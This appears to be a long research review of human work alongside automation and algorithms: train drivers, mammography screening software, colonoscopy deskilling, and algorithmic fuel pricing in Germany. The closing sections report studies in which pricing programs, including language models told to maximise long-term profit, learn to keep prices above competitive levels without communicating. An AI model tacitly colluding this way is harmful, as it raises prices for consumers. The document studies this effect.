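Seafarers had to adapt to systems already on board, while train drivers in the United Kingdom also had to deal with machines that their managers predicted but that mostly did not yet exist. *Competing with smart machines* (Fisher and Fleming, 2025) is an in-depth qualitative study of passenger train drivers and their managers. The drivers worked with algorithms and semi-automated trains, in which the technology does part of the job and a driver remains in the cab.

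Fisher and Fleming argue that conjoined agency, a term from Murray and colleagues, has a dark side, although researchers often present it as better than simply subordinating workers to machines. Working with the automated systems taxed train drivers' stamina. Managers made this worse by telling drivers that driverless trains were imminent, which left them feeling that they had to compete with these future robots. Fisher and Fleming call the result "human robotic mimesis", meaning that workers try to perform like robots and often fail.

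*The eyes and ears of the railway* (Fisher and Chung, 2025) shows how train drivers already had to prove that they were awake. Fisher and Chung interviewed 46 drivers, managers and company directors, and Fisher also trained on a driving simulator. A driver must keep constant pressure on a foot pedal and press a button within seconds whenever a buzzer sounds, or the train may stop. Managers download records of the train's movements and discuss them with the driver. None of these devices has to learn from data, because the brakes respond in the same way every time a driver releases the pedal or fails to press the button in time.

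A foot on the pedal shows that the driver is there, but it is little evidence that she is thinking about the next signal. To stay attentive, some drivers describe each action aloud as they perform it, which they call commentary driving. Others ask themselves what their speed is, what the last signal showed and which station comes next, or sing quietly so that the passengers don't hear.

A railway presentation published by SINTEF (2019) warns that people who monitor a system can become worse at detecting problems after only 20 to 30 minutes. It also describes an incident at Llanbadarn in Wales in 2011, when a train ran on to a level crossing with the barriers raised after its driver failed to notice a signal. *Myths versus facts*, from the European Union's railway agency (ERA), warns that automation can cause accidents if it leaves people with badly designed monitoring tasks.

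### Why the jobs went in different directions

People at the trading firm seem to have moved to more skilled work, while the ferry crews' work shrank and the train drivers' work became more tiring. At least three differences between the cases could explain these different outcomes.

| Case | Work left to people | What they could change | Aims and pressure from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading firm | Auditing predictions and correcting the causes of errors | The algorithm and the data collection | Predictions that meet the firm's requirements |
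| Ferries | Waiting, then taking over when necessary | Whether the system was running | Better performance and safety |
| Trains | Staying attentive and responding to hazards | Whether the train moved | Punctual trains, and talk of replacing drivers |

The type of task is the simplest explanation. An analyst can study a wrong prediction the next day with a colleague, whereas a navigator may have only seconds to respond to a wrong turn. The navigator also has to keep watching during crossings when nothing goes wrong, and the evidence on vigilance suggests that people do this badly.

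The analyst also gets better feedback than the crew. In the tanker example, every ship unloads somewhere regardless of what the algorithm predicts, so an audit can check every prediction. When a navigator takes over, nobody finds out whether the system would have docked safely without her. This makes it hard for the crew to learn which takeovers were necessary, even if they keep careful records.

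But analytical work alone does not protect a job. A loan officer who always follows the score is also doing analytical work on paper. In most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, people could accept or reject the machine's answer but could not improve the machine. The trading firm could have given its staff a similar job, clicking "accept" on one prediction after another. Analytical work made auditing possible, but someone still had to give the staff the time and the right to do it.

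The right to change the system might therefore matter more. The train drivers help to test this because they have an unusually strong right to refuse. About 96 per cent belong to the same union, and Fisher and Chung found that they regularly resist pressure to keep trains moving. The pressure comes from the control rooms of private train companies, which can be fined for delays. One driver refused to leave a station because a woman on the platform was threatening to jump. Control room staff rang every ten minutes, and the driver got home at three in the morning.

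Drivers also know how to refuse an instruction without being overruled. One driver asks controllers to confirm that they are telling him to break the rule book, and most then go and make a phone call. Others ring the signaller, who works for the public body that runs the tracks and has less reason to worry about fines. Much of this authority comes from information that nobody else has. A driver who has covered the same track for years can feel an unfamiliar bump and report a fault that controllers cannot see.

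So these drivers have both the formal right to stop and considerable authority in practice, but Fisher and Fleming still found that the work was exhausting. This suggests that a right to override is not enough to make a job better, and that a right to change the system may be what counts. The test is imperfect because the refusals mostly concern orders from control rooms rather than decisions by algorithms, and the two studies may not cover the same drivers.

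The trading firm may also have let people alter the algorithm because mistakes there did little harm. A ferry company could not allow each navigator to rewrite the docking software between crossings, since a bad change could injure passengers. But it could have crews record each time they took over from the software, and require the designers to explain what the system was doing at the time. The type of task limits how people can use a right to change the system, but rarely rules out that right altogether.

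Management's aims explain the outcome least well on the ferries, where the goals were better performance and safety but the crews still ended up bored. Asbjørn Lein Aalberg, who interviewed the 31 seafarers, told Norwegian SciTech News that he thinks their scepticism has more to do with changes in the nature of the work than with fear for their jobs. A captain, for example, might lose the independence captains have long had.

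Threats to introduce driverless trains seem to have done harm of their own. They changed how drivers worked before any driverless train had arrived, so the installed technology cannot explain the effect. Management's aims can also influence who gets to change a system. A manager who expects to run trains without drivers in a few years has little reason to pay drivers to help improve the current equipment.

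The most plausible account combines the three. The task determines how much watching people have to do, and they can act on what they notice only if they have the right to change the system. Threats of replacement make a tiring job worse. This interpretation is reasonable, but three cases that differ in so many ways cannot establish it.

Interviews are good at revealing things that researchers didn't think to measure. A survey about workload, for example, would probably not have asked about imitating robots. Interviews are much worse at separating causes, because people cannot observe what their job would have been like without the machine. Drivers who hear that robots will replace them also have a reason to stress what only a human can do, and designers have a reason to describe a tidy system. Fisher and Chung recruited many participants through referrals from earlier ones, which may have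 brought in people with similar views.

The ferry operators spoke soon after the new technology arrived, so some of their problems may have been temporary, but boredom and loss of skill could easily get worse with time. A ferry company with several similar ships could find out more by giving half its crews regular meetings with the designers and a budget for changes, then testing all the crews' manual docking in a simulator a year later.

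## Cancer screening: dividing the work between doctors and software

Breast screening programmes have compared screening with and without software on hundreds of thousands of women, the kind of comparison that the transport studies lacked. The programmes invite healthy women for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every couple of years. Nearly all the images show no cancer, so radiologists (doctors who interpret medical images) spend most of their reading time confirming that nothing is wrong.

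### Where software can join two doctors

In double reading, two radiologists examine each woman's mammograms independently. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the German procedure, in which both doctors discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference if either finds something suspicious. If the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for further tests. Out of every 1,000 women in the study, about 118 had their mammograms discussed at a conference, 42 were recalled and six were diagnosed with cancer.

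European guidelines recommend that two doctors read each scan, but several countries have too few experienced breast radiologists to do this easily, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. Software can help by replacing one of the two doctors, or by sorting scans by risk so that two doctors read only the riskiest. It can also clear normal-looking scans without a doctor reading them, or warn a doctor who has judged a scan normal when the software scores it as highly suspicious.

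The table shows what happens to 1,000 scans under each arrangement. It covers two difficult tumours, one that the software scores low and one that it scores high but doctors tend to overlook.

| Arrangement | Readings by doctors | Tumour that the software scores low | Tumour that doctors tend to overlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading, no software | 2,000 | Two doctors can catch it | Both doctors may miss it |
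| Software replaces one doctor | 1,000 | One doctor can catch it | Software sends it to the conference |
| Software sorts by risk | 1,120 | One doctor can catch it | Two doctors read it and may miss it |
| Software clears normal scans | 860 | Nobody can catch it | Two doctors read it and may miss it |
| Software warns after the decision | 2,000, plus about 9 second looks | Two doctors can catch it | A doctor gets a warning and looks again |

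The figures for sorting assume that 120 scans go to two doctors, which would roughly match the workload in a Swedish trial. Those for clearing assume that the software clears 570 scans, close to the share it classed as normal in Germany. Clearing saves the most work, but it is the only arrangement in which a mistake by the software is final. In the others, doctors can still dismiss a tumour the software found, either at the conference or by rejecting the warning.

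Programmes can also keep both doctors and add the software as a third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how the ScreenTrustCAD study did this, sending scans above a set risk score to the conference even if neither doctor had selected them. Researchers also used the study to compare software plus one doctor with two doctors. Eisemann and colleagues report that software plus one doctor found 4 per cent more cancers and recalled 4 per cent fewer women.

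With sorting, most scans are read by one fewer doctor than in double reading, and none are read by more. Sorting can therefore find more cancers than double reading only if doctors also start to read differently.

### MASAI: one doctor or two

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested the use of software to sort mammograms in Sweden's public screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with software or to ordinary double reading, and later excluded 19. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the size of each group.

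The software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images, according to Lund University.

| Result | With software | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
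| Women recalled (first 80,033 women only) | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Cancers that surfaced after screening, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity: share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity: share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent less reading. In an interim analysis in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the false-positive rate, the share of all screened women who were recalled but did not have cancer, was 1.5 per cent in both groups. The slightly higher recall rate in that analysis therefore seems to reflect extra cancers more than extra false alarms.

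Since sorting adds no readers, doctors probably found the extra cancers because they read the mammograms differently. The marks may have led them to small tumours, a score of 10 may have made them more willing to recall patients, and a lighter workload may have left them more attentive. MASAI tested the sorting and the marks together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

Finding more cancers raises the detection rate but does not always help women. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms, and treating them does only harm. Others would have been found at the next screening, and the delay would have done little harm.

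A better test of screening is the number of interval cancers. These are diagnosed after a woman's scan was judged clear, either before her next screening or within two years of her last one. Some of these tumours grew quickly after the scan, but others were already visible on it. If software helps doctors find dangerous tumours sooner, there should be fewer interval cancers.

In MASAI, the interval cancer rate was 12 per cent lower with software, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The researchers had defined "non-inferior" as ruling out an increase of more than 20 per cent, so the software passed narrowly. This is good evidence that programmes can save a lot of reading without missing many more cancers, but it does not establish that they would miss fewer. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes the researchers' warning that the trial was too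 small to show superiority. By a rough calculation, a trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of this size.

Doctors using software found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.21 fewer per 1,000 surfaced afterwards. Taken at face value, these figures mean that about one in seven of the extra cancers would have surfaced before the next screening. Many of the others may have become dangerous later and some never would have, but two years of follow-up cannot show which.

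The higher sensitivity partly reflects the same problem. With 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women, sensitivity would have risen to about 78 per cent even if the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76. Only about a third of the improvement comes from the lower interval cancer rate.

The types of interval cancer showed encouraging signs. The software group had 75 invasive interval cancers, compared with 89 in the comparison group, and 38 that were larger than two centimetres or more advanced, compared with 48. Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive, so they are a reason to compare them again in a larger trial.

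According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported when its final results appeared in January 2026. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the software version used in MASAI with a newer one on stored Norwegian scans. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 per cent, but both versions gave it to only about 45 per cent of interval cancers. A programme that copied MASAI's rule with the new version would therefore be using a somewhat different system from the one in the trial, and more than half of the interval cancers would still have gone to a single doctor.

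### PRAIM: doctors who chose when to use the software

Eisemann and colleagues' study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. It was much larger than MASAI but was not randomized. For each scan, the 119 radiologists could choose between their usual viewing program and a new one with software from the company Vara. The new viewer tagged scans that looked clearly normal, though doctors still read every scan. It also had a "safety net" that warned doctors when they had just judged a scan normal but the software had scored it as highly suspicious.

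The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two doctors had used the new viewer. For 59 per cent of these women, only one doctor had used it.

During the study, the researchers learned that some doctors used the new viewer for scans tagged as normal, then switched back to the old one for the rest. They switched back because, for part of the study, the new viewer could not enlarge all four images together. At the consensus conference, annotations from one viewer also did not display properly in the other, so doctors found it easier to use the same program as their colleagues. This unplanned arrangement put a disproportionate share of the suspicious scans in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues call the resulting selection bias "severe", and they had to replace their planned analysis.

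The researchers weighted each scan based on how likely that pair of doctors was to use the new viewer, given whether the scan had a normal tag. Suppose a pair used it for 90 out of 100 tagged scans. Each of those 90 gets a weight of 0.1 and each of the other 10 gets 0.9, so each group has a total weight of 9. Scans for which doctors nearly always made the same choice count for little because there are few scans to compare them with.

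| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, the detection rate was 17.6 per cent higher with software (95 per cent confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8). The adjustment more than doubled the difference in cancers found, and changed the recall result from six more per 1,000 women with software to one fewer. A large change is unsurprising when some doctors recall far more women than others, but the main findings therefore depend on the adjustment being right.

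Weighting can remove only differences that the researchers accounted for. A doctor might have opened an untagged scan in the new viewer, noticed something worrying and written her report in the old one. That would have hidden some of the software's benefit, while other habits could have exaggerated it. To check for leftover bias, the researchers repeated the analysis with a placebo intervention and found a difference of 0.8 per cent. The small difference is reassuring, but its interval ran from −9.9 to 11.6 per cent, so a moderate bias remains possible.

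PRAIM therefore provides moderate evidence that the software caused the rise in detection. MASAI makes a causal effect more believable because it assigned women at random, though it tested a different way of using the software. More than half of the extra cancers in PRAIM were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts, and some of these never become dangerous. Eisemann and colleagues say it will take two to three years of follow-up to learn whether interval cancers fell.

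The study's records of how doctors used the software's output are easier to interpret. In the AI group, doctors saw 2,233 safety-net warnings and accepted 1,077. The accepted warnings led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or fewer than three recalls for each cancer. Doctors also recalled 1,905 women whose scans the software had tagged as normal, and found 20 cancers, or about 95 recalls for each. A programme has to decide whether finding one more cancer is worth about 94 false alarms and the time spent reading scans tagged as normal.

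The doctors seem to have adjusted their effort too. Their median reading time was 16 seconds for scans tagged as normal and 30 seconds for those without a tag or warning. Some of this difference may come from doctors relying too much on the tags, but normal scans are probably quicker to read anyway, and the researchers could not measure reading times in the comparison group.

### What simulations foresaw

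Before PRAIM's results came out, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) simulated the same approach with an earlier version of the software in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, a study funded by Vara. They ran the software on stored German scans and kept its answer where it was confident. Elsewhere they used the original doctor's decision, so the software in effect left the cases it was unsure about to a doctor, as in the photograph experiments.

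On scans from two sites not used in training, a single doctor found 87.2 per cent of the cancers that double reading had found, and correctly cleared 93.4 per cent of normal scans. The software alone did worse, at 84.6 and 91.3 per cent. Together, the doctor and the software outperformed the doctor alone, at 89.8 and 94.3 per cent, with the software clearing 63 per cent of the scans.

The researchers could also compare 16 pairs of thresholds without involving any patients. The pair that found the most cancers found 93.3 per cent of them, but it cleared only 44.5 per cent of scans and passed fewer normal scans than the doctor. Another pair cleared 73.8 per cent of scans and raised fewer false alarms, but found slightly fewer cancers than the doctor. A screening programme can use such a comparison to discard many poor settings before trying any on patients.

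To get these results, Leibig and colleagues had to assume that doctors would accept every confident answer. In PRAIM, doctors rejected just over half of the warnings they saw and sent about 5 per cent of the scans tagged as normal to a conference. The simulation also had every doctor using the software on every scan, so it could not have predicted that some doctors would use the software mainly for easy scans.

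The simulation predicted the software's part of the work much better. PRAIM's software tagged 57 per cent of scans as normal, not far below the simulated 63. In a conference abstract, Bunk, Byng and colleagues simulated a whole screening programme and predicted that the share of cancers found would rise from 59.7 to 63.6 per cent. That is about 6.5 per cent more cancers, near the bottom of PRAIM's range of 5.7 to 30.8 per cent.

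The simulated gain might be too low partly because stored records often do not show whether women whom only the software would have flagged had cancer. A bank's files have a similar gap, since they do not show whether refused applicants would have repaid. In PRAIM, doctors could recall the women flagged only by the software and find out. Some of the tumours they found this way might never have caused symptoms, so the higher field result does not necessarily mean a greater benefit.

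Simulations can also overestimate the benefit of a correct mark, because a mark helps only if the doctor believes it. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, ran software on the earlier mammograms of 429 women who later had interval cancers. Eisemann and colleagues conclude from research of this kind that AI can detect 20 to 40 per cent of the interval cancers that are visible in hindsight. The fall in interval cancers in MASAI was smaller, at 12 per cent, though that estimate has wide uncertainty and not all interval cancers are visible on the earlier scan.

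Researchers could partly predict the outcome of these arrangements. They correctly predicted that doctors with software would find more cancers, and they came close on how many scans the software would call normal. They could not predict how many warnings doctors would reject or which scans doctors would read without the software, and these choices affected both the results and how easy they were to interpret.

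The same caution applies to PRAIM's most tempting result, which also comes from a simulation. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if no doctor had read the scans that the software tagged as normal. Reading would have fallen by 57 per cent and recalls by 15 per cent, and detection would still have been 16.7 per cent higher than in the comparison group. But they assumed that doctors would have made the same decisions on the remaining scans. Doctors who knew that the software had removed the easy scans might read the rest more carefully, or recall more of the women.

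### Doctors working without the software again

All of these results describe doctors working with software available. Colonoscopy provides evidence on what happens when the software is switched off. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the patient's bowel and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

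In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, as part of a trial in which it switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with those from "off" days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre, while doctors got used to the system.

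The detection rate without software fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). This fall of 6.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, which matter most for cancer risk, per examination as before.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors had come to rely on the software and were less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies when they used software, and another in which doctors who expected software support found fewer cancers on mammograms.

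But this observational study compared two periods, and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations, including those done with software, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London argues in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that busier or more tired doctors might have missed more growths. He also doubts that doctors with an average of over 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits.

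Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The study also did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera, which can strongly affect what they find.

With software, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, also below the original 28.4 per cent, though that difference could be due to chance. In randomised trials, such software had raised detection by about eight percentage points on average. The study cannot show whether the doctors had become so much less attentive that the software could not make up for it, or whether something about the patients or the schedule lowered detection on all days.

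If the loss is real, it also affects how to read other trials. The software seems to help within the later period, because 25.3 is higher than 22.4, but not when compared with the doctors' earlier performance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the software's benefit by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance it had already worsened. PRAIM could have the same problem, since most of its radiologists contributed scans to both groups.

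A Norwegian trial had different results. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of the software. They measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres.

The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9 per cent of examinations before using the software, 39.5 per cent with it and 36.3 per cent afterwards. Only the rise with software was significant after adjustment. The six experienced doctors' rates stayed about the same, at 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent. Neither group showed a clear loss of skill or a lasting gain.

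Pedersen and colleagues think the disagreement may come from timing. The Polish doctors worked without software on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. A drop in attention could therefore be real but temporary. The Norwegian trial also has weaknesses. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, so the less experienced ones may have improved with practice, which may have hidden a loss. Three doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

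The Polish situation is closer to what a hospital would face if its software failed for a day. In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be shifting their attention to other parts of the examination, and that this is harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills needed when software fails or misleads. They recommend measuring doctors' performance separately with and without software, and scheduling regular practice with it switched off. Both seem a small burden compared with the harm of missed cancers, though nobody in these studies tested whether such practice works.

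Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as hypothesis-generating in a reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics. The original article calls for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work both with and without software. But if the effect on attention lasts for weeks, it would carry over into the periods without software, so a trial would also need some centres that never use the software.

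## Fuel pricing in Germany: when competitors delegate too

When a petrol station hands its pricing to software, the effect depends partly on who or what sets prices at neighbouring stations, because drivers compare prices and fill up where fuel is cheaper. The results of a breast screening programme, by contrast, do not depend on which software the hospital in the next town uses. Of the five reasons why delegation is hard to predict, the response of outsiders is probably the one a firm can least test on its own.

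*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied what happened to margins when German petrol stations adopted pricing software. It was the first study of widespread adoption to use real market data.

### Finding the stations that adopted

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report price changes within one minute to a public body, the Market Transparency Unit for Fuels. Websites, apps and car navigation systems pass the prices on to motorists. The researchers used the records from 2016 to 2018, which covered 16,027 stations according to a draft of the study (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021). They subtracted taxes and the regional wholesale price from each station's average daytime price, which left an average margin of 8.3 cents on a litre that cost about €1.36.

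No public list shows which stations use pricing software, so the researchers inferred adoption from pricing behaviour. For each measure of a station's behaviour, they looked for the week that best divided the record into two different patterns. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two measures had such a break within four weeks of each other. According to two of the four researchers (Clark and Ershov, 2023), the measures in the final version were the number of price changes a day, the speed of response to competitors, and how strongly prices responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. About 20 per cent of stations met the test. Most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when trade publications reported that the software had become widely available in Germany.

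It is unclear which software these stations used. A German trade magazine reported in December 2017 that operators had been able to buy software from the Danish company a2i Systems since that summer, and Harrington (2024) writes that stations in Germany widely adopted it. But a2i told the researchers that it had never been active in the German market. The draft's results hold under stricter definitions of adoption, and misclassifying individual stations would usually make an effect look smaller. Still, the study identifies stations that began to price as if they had software, and these may not be exactly the stations that bought it.

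### Separating cause from coincidence

Comparing adopters with other stations could be misleading. A well-run station might be more likely to buy software and to earn more even without it, while a struggling station might buy it because its margins are falling. A comparison in the draft that adjusted only for known differences found almost no effect.

The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, meaning something that makes adoption more likely but should not affect margins in any other way. They chose the share of a brand's other stations that had already adopted. A brand's head office may train staff or pay some of the costs, but it is unlikely to choose a national pricing system because a supermarket has opened next to one station. In the draft, when this share rose by 10 percentage points, a station's chance of adopting rose by about 6.5 points.

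The method would give misleading results if brands that promoted the software also told their stations to aim for higher margins. As one check, the researchers replaced each station's brand with a different one in the data, and the effect disappeared, as it should. They also tried the quality of local broadband as the instrument, since the software needs a good connection, and found similar but somewhat larger effects. The number of local rivals provides another check, because a head-office order to raise margins should also have affected stations with no competitors nearby.

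### Margins rose when every station adopted

In the published article, adoption raised margins only at stations with local competitors. In markets of two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted. The draft gives detailed estimates for stations that share a postcode, and the intervals in the last column are calculated from its standard errors.

| Stations | Change in average margin, cents per litre | Approximate 95% interval |
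|---|---|---|
| Adopter with no rival in its postcode | +0.3 | −0.7 to 1.3 |
| Adopter with at least one rival | +0.9 | 0.5 to 1.3 |
| Pair in which one station adopts | −0.8 | −2.4 to 0.8 |
| Pair in which both adopt | +3.2 | 0.8 to 5.6 |

The increase of 3.2 cents is about 38 per cent of the usual margin. Pump prices rose by about 4 cents a litre where both stations adopted pricing algorithms, which adds about €2 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

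The estimates in the first two rows differ by only 0.6 cents, and the first is so uncertain that chance could explain the difference. The contrast between one adopter and two is more convincing because those estimates are 4 cents apart, but it depends on few postcodes. Of the nearly 1,300 postcodes with two stations, 780 never had an adopter, 390 had only one, and about 100 had two.

The estimate has changed between versions, as might be expected with so few pairs. The increase where both stations adopted was 28 per cent in a working paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020). Clark and Ershov's summary of the version accepted for publication puts it at almost 40 per cent for markets of two or three stations, and the average effect on all adopters at about 15 per cent. The announcement of a talk by Ershov, MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), gives 30 per cent for the same small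 markets. All the small-market figures fall within the draft's interval of about 10 to 66 per cent, so the direction of the effect deserves more confidence than any of the exact figures.

The increase also took a long time to appear. In the draft, margins were 0.6 cents higher in the first six months after both stations had adopted, 1.2 cents higher in the next six, and 3.9 cents higher after that. Only the last figure was significant at the 5 per cent level. Second-year data exist only for pairs in which both stations had adopted by late 2017, so some of the growth may reflect differences between those pairs and the others.

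In these pairs, the chance that a station followed its rival's price cut within five minutes also rose by 18 percentage points, with no similar change for price increases. In pairs without software, the station that was usually more expensive undercut the other on about three days a month. This practically stopped where both stations had adopted the software. Faster reactions were one of the signs the researchers used to identify adopters, so the method accounts for some of the change in response to cuts, but not for the higher margins or the lack of a similar change for price increases.

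### How two programs can learn to keep prices high

Suppose two stations, Adler and Brandt, face each other across a road, and each can charge a high or a low price. The table shows their profits per hour, with Adler's first.

| | Brandt charges the high price | Brandt charges the low price |
|---|---|---|
| **Adler charges the high price** | €50, €50 | €20, €70 |
| **Adler charges the low price** | €70, €20 | €30, €30 |

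If they competed for only one hour, Adler would earn more with the low price whether Brandt charged the high price (€70 instead of €50) or the low one (€30 instead of €20). The same is true for Brandt, so both would charge the low price and earn €30 each. This is ordinary competition, and motorists benefit from the low prices.

Now suppose they compete hour after hour, and Brandt's software always charges whatever Adler charged an hour earlier. Adler's program has no information about this rule. It keeps an estimate of what each price is worth in each situation, including the profits that follow later, and corrects the estimate after every hour. Most of the time it picks the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes it tries another at random. If each hour's profit counts for 90 per cent as much as the previous hour's, the three main options are worth:

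- keeping the price high: 50 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 500
- cutting it for one hour, then going back: 70 + 0.9 × 20 + 0.81 × 500 = 493
- cutting it for good: 70 + 0.9 × 300 = 340

After enough trials, Adler's program will keep the price high, because lower profits have followed each cut. Nobody has told it to cooperate, and the stations have exchanged nothing except public prices. If Brandt's price had stayed high whatever Adler did, a permanent cut would have been worth 700, and the program would have learned to undercut. So the same program can undercut one rival and keep prices high against another.

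Whether a price cut pays also depends on how quickly Brandt reacts. The cut earns Adler an extra €20 an hour until Brandt follows, then costs Adler €20 an hour until both prices go back up. Ignoring the small discount on later profits, the cut pays only if Brandt's delay is longer than the period of low prices that follows. Adler may gain for several hours if Brandt's manager checks prices twice a day, but gains less than €2 if Brandt's software follows within five minutes.

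A rule that makes prices public lets motorists find cheap fuel but also lets rival software detect a cut almost at once. A promise to match prices can have a similar effect without any learning. In 2015 Shell guaranteed its German loyalty-card holders the lowest price among the ten nearest stations. Assad and colleagues cite two studies that found average petrol prices rose very quickly afterwards.

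### Simulated sellers and the time they need

In the example, Brandt's rule is fixed. Learning is harder when both programs learn at the same time, because each one's estimates become outdated as the other changes its prices. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether programs could reach high prices anyway. The programs used Q-learning, the same method of estimating and correcting that Adler's program uses, in a standard model of repeated price competition.

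The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When one cut its price, prices stayed low for a limited period, and then both gradually returned to the high price. The result also held when the sellers had different costs or demand, when the number of sellers changed, and under several kinds of uncertainty.

The obvious objection is that the programs learned very slowly. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) compares the million rounds they needed with the German petrol market, where prices change about once an hour and a million rounds would therefore take about 114 years. Calvano and colleagues assumed that a round might last only a few minutes, but even then, learning from scratch would take several years. A supplier could shorten this by training the program on past data or in a simulator before selling it, and Clark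 and Ershov report that commercial pricing programs start with historical data. *Convergence to collusion* tries to speed up learning with a newer method.

Language models don't need this training period, because their developers have already trained them on large amounts of text. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two of them in charge of competing firms in the same kind of simulated market. They instructed each model in ordinary words to maximise its firm's long-term profit, without mentioning cooperation or telling it that its competitor was a computer. Each model had access to both firms' past prices and its own sales. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level.

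Small changes in the instructions made a large difference. One version repeated that the model should focus on long-term profit, and another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices than the second, with profits close to what a single owner of both firms would earn. A manager could easily write either instruction without thinking about collusion.

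The models also wrote out their reasoning, which often mentioned the risk of price wars. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset some simulations to an earlier point and replaced the models' written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars from another session. The models then set substantially higher prices, which is good evidence that the reasoning at least partly caused their pricing. Researchers could not have tested this so directly with human managers.

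An August 2026 version of the paper reports that the main results also hold for the newer model GPT-5.2, and when the two firms use different kinds of pricing agents. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models chose how much of several products to sell, rather than what to charge, and divided the products between them. These markets are still simulations, in which no new competitor can open a cheaper station nearby. But the slowness of Q-learning is no longer a good reason to doubt that software could learn to keep prices high in practice.

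### Have the programs learned to cooperate?

High prices do not prove that programs have learned to respond to each other's cuts. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes a dispute about what causes them. Some researchers have shown that prices can look collusive because the programs explored too little. If Adler's program stops trying low prices too early, it may never learn that undercutting would be profitable. Others trace high prices to the structure of the learning rule. Motorists pay the same in either case, but better-designed software would fix the lack of exploration and might worsen coordination that looks deliberate.

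The German results fit learned coordination better than a failure to learn how to compete. Margins rose over time, whereas if the software had simply failed to learn to compete, they should have been high from the start and then stayed there or fallen as it improved. Assad and colleagues also tested the theory that prices increase for all sellers when one of them can change its prices faster than the others. They found no significant change in margins at stations whose only rival had adopted the software. The researchers had no access to the programs, so these results don't show what the programs were computing.

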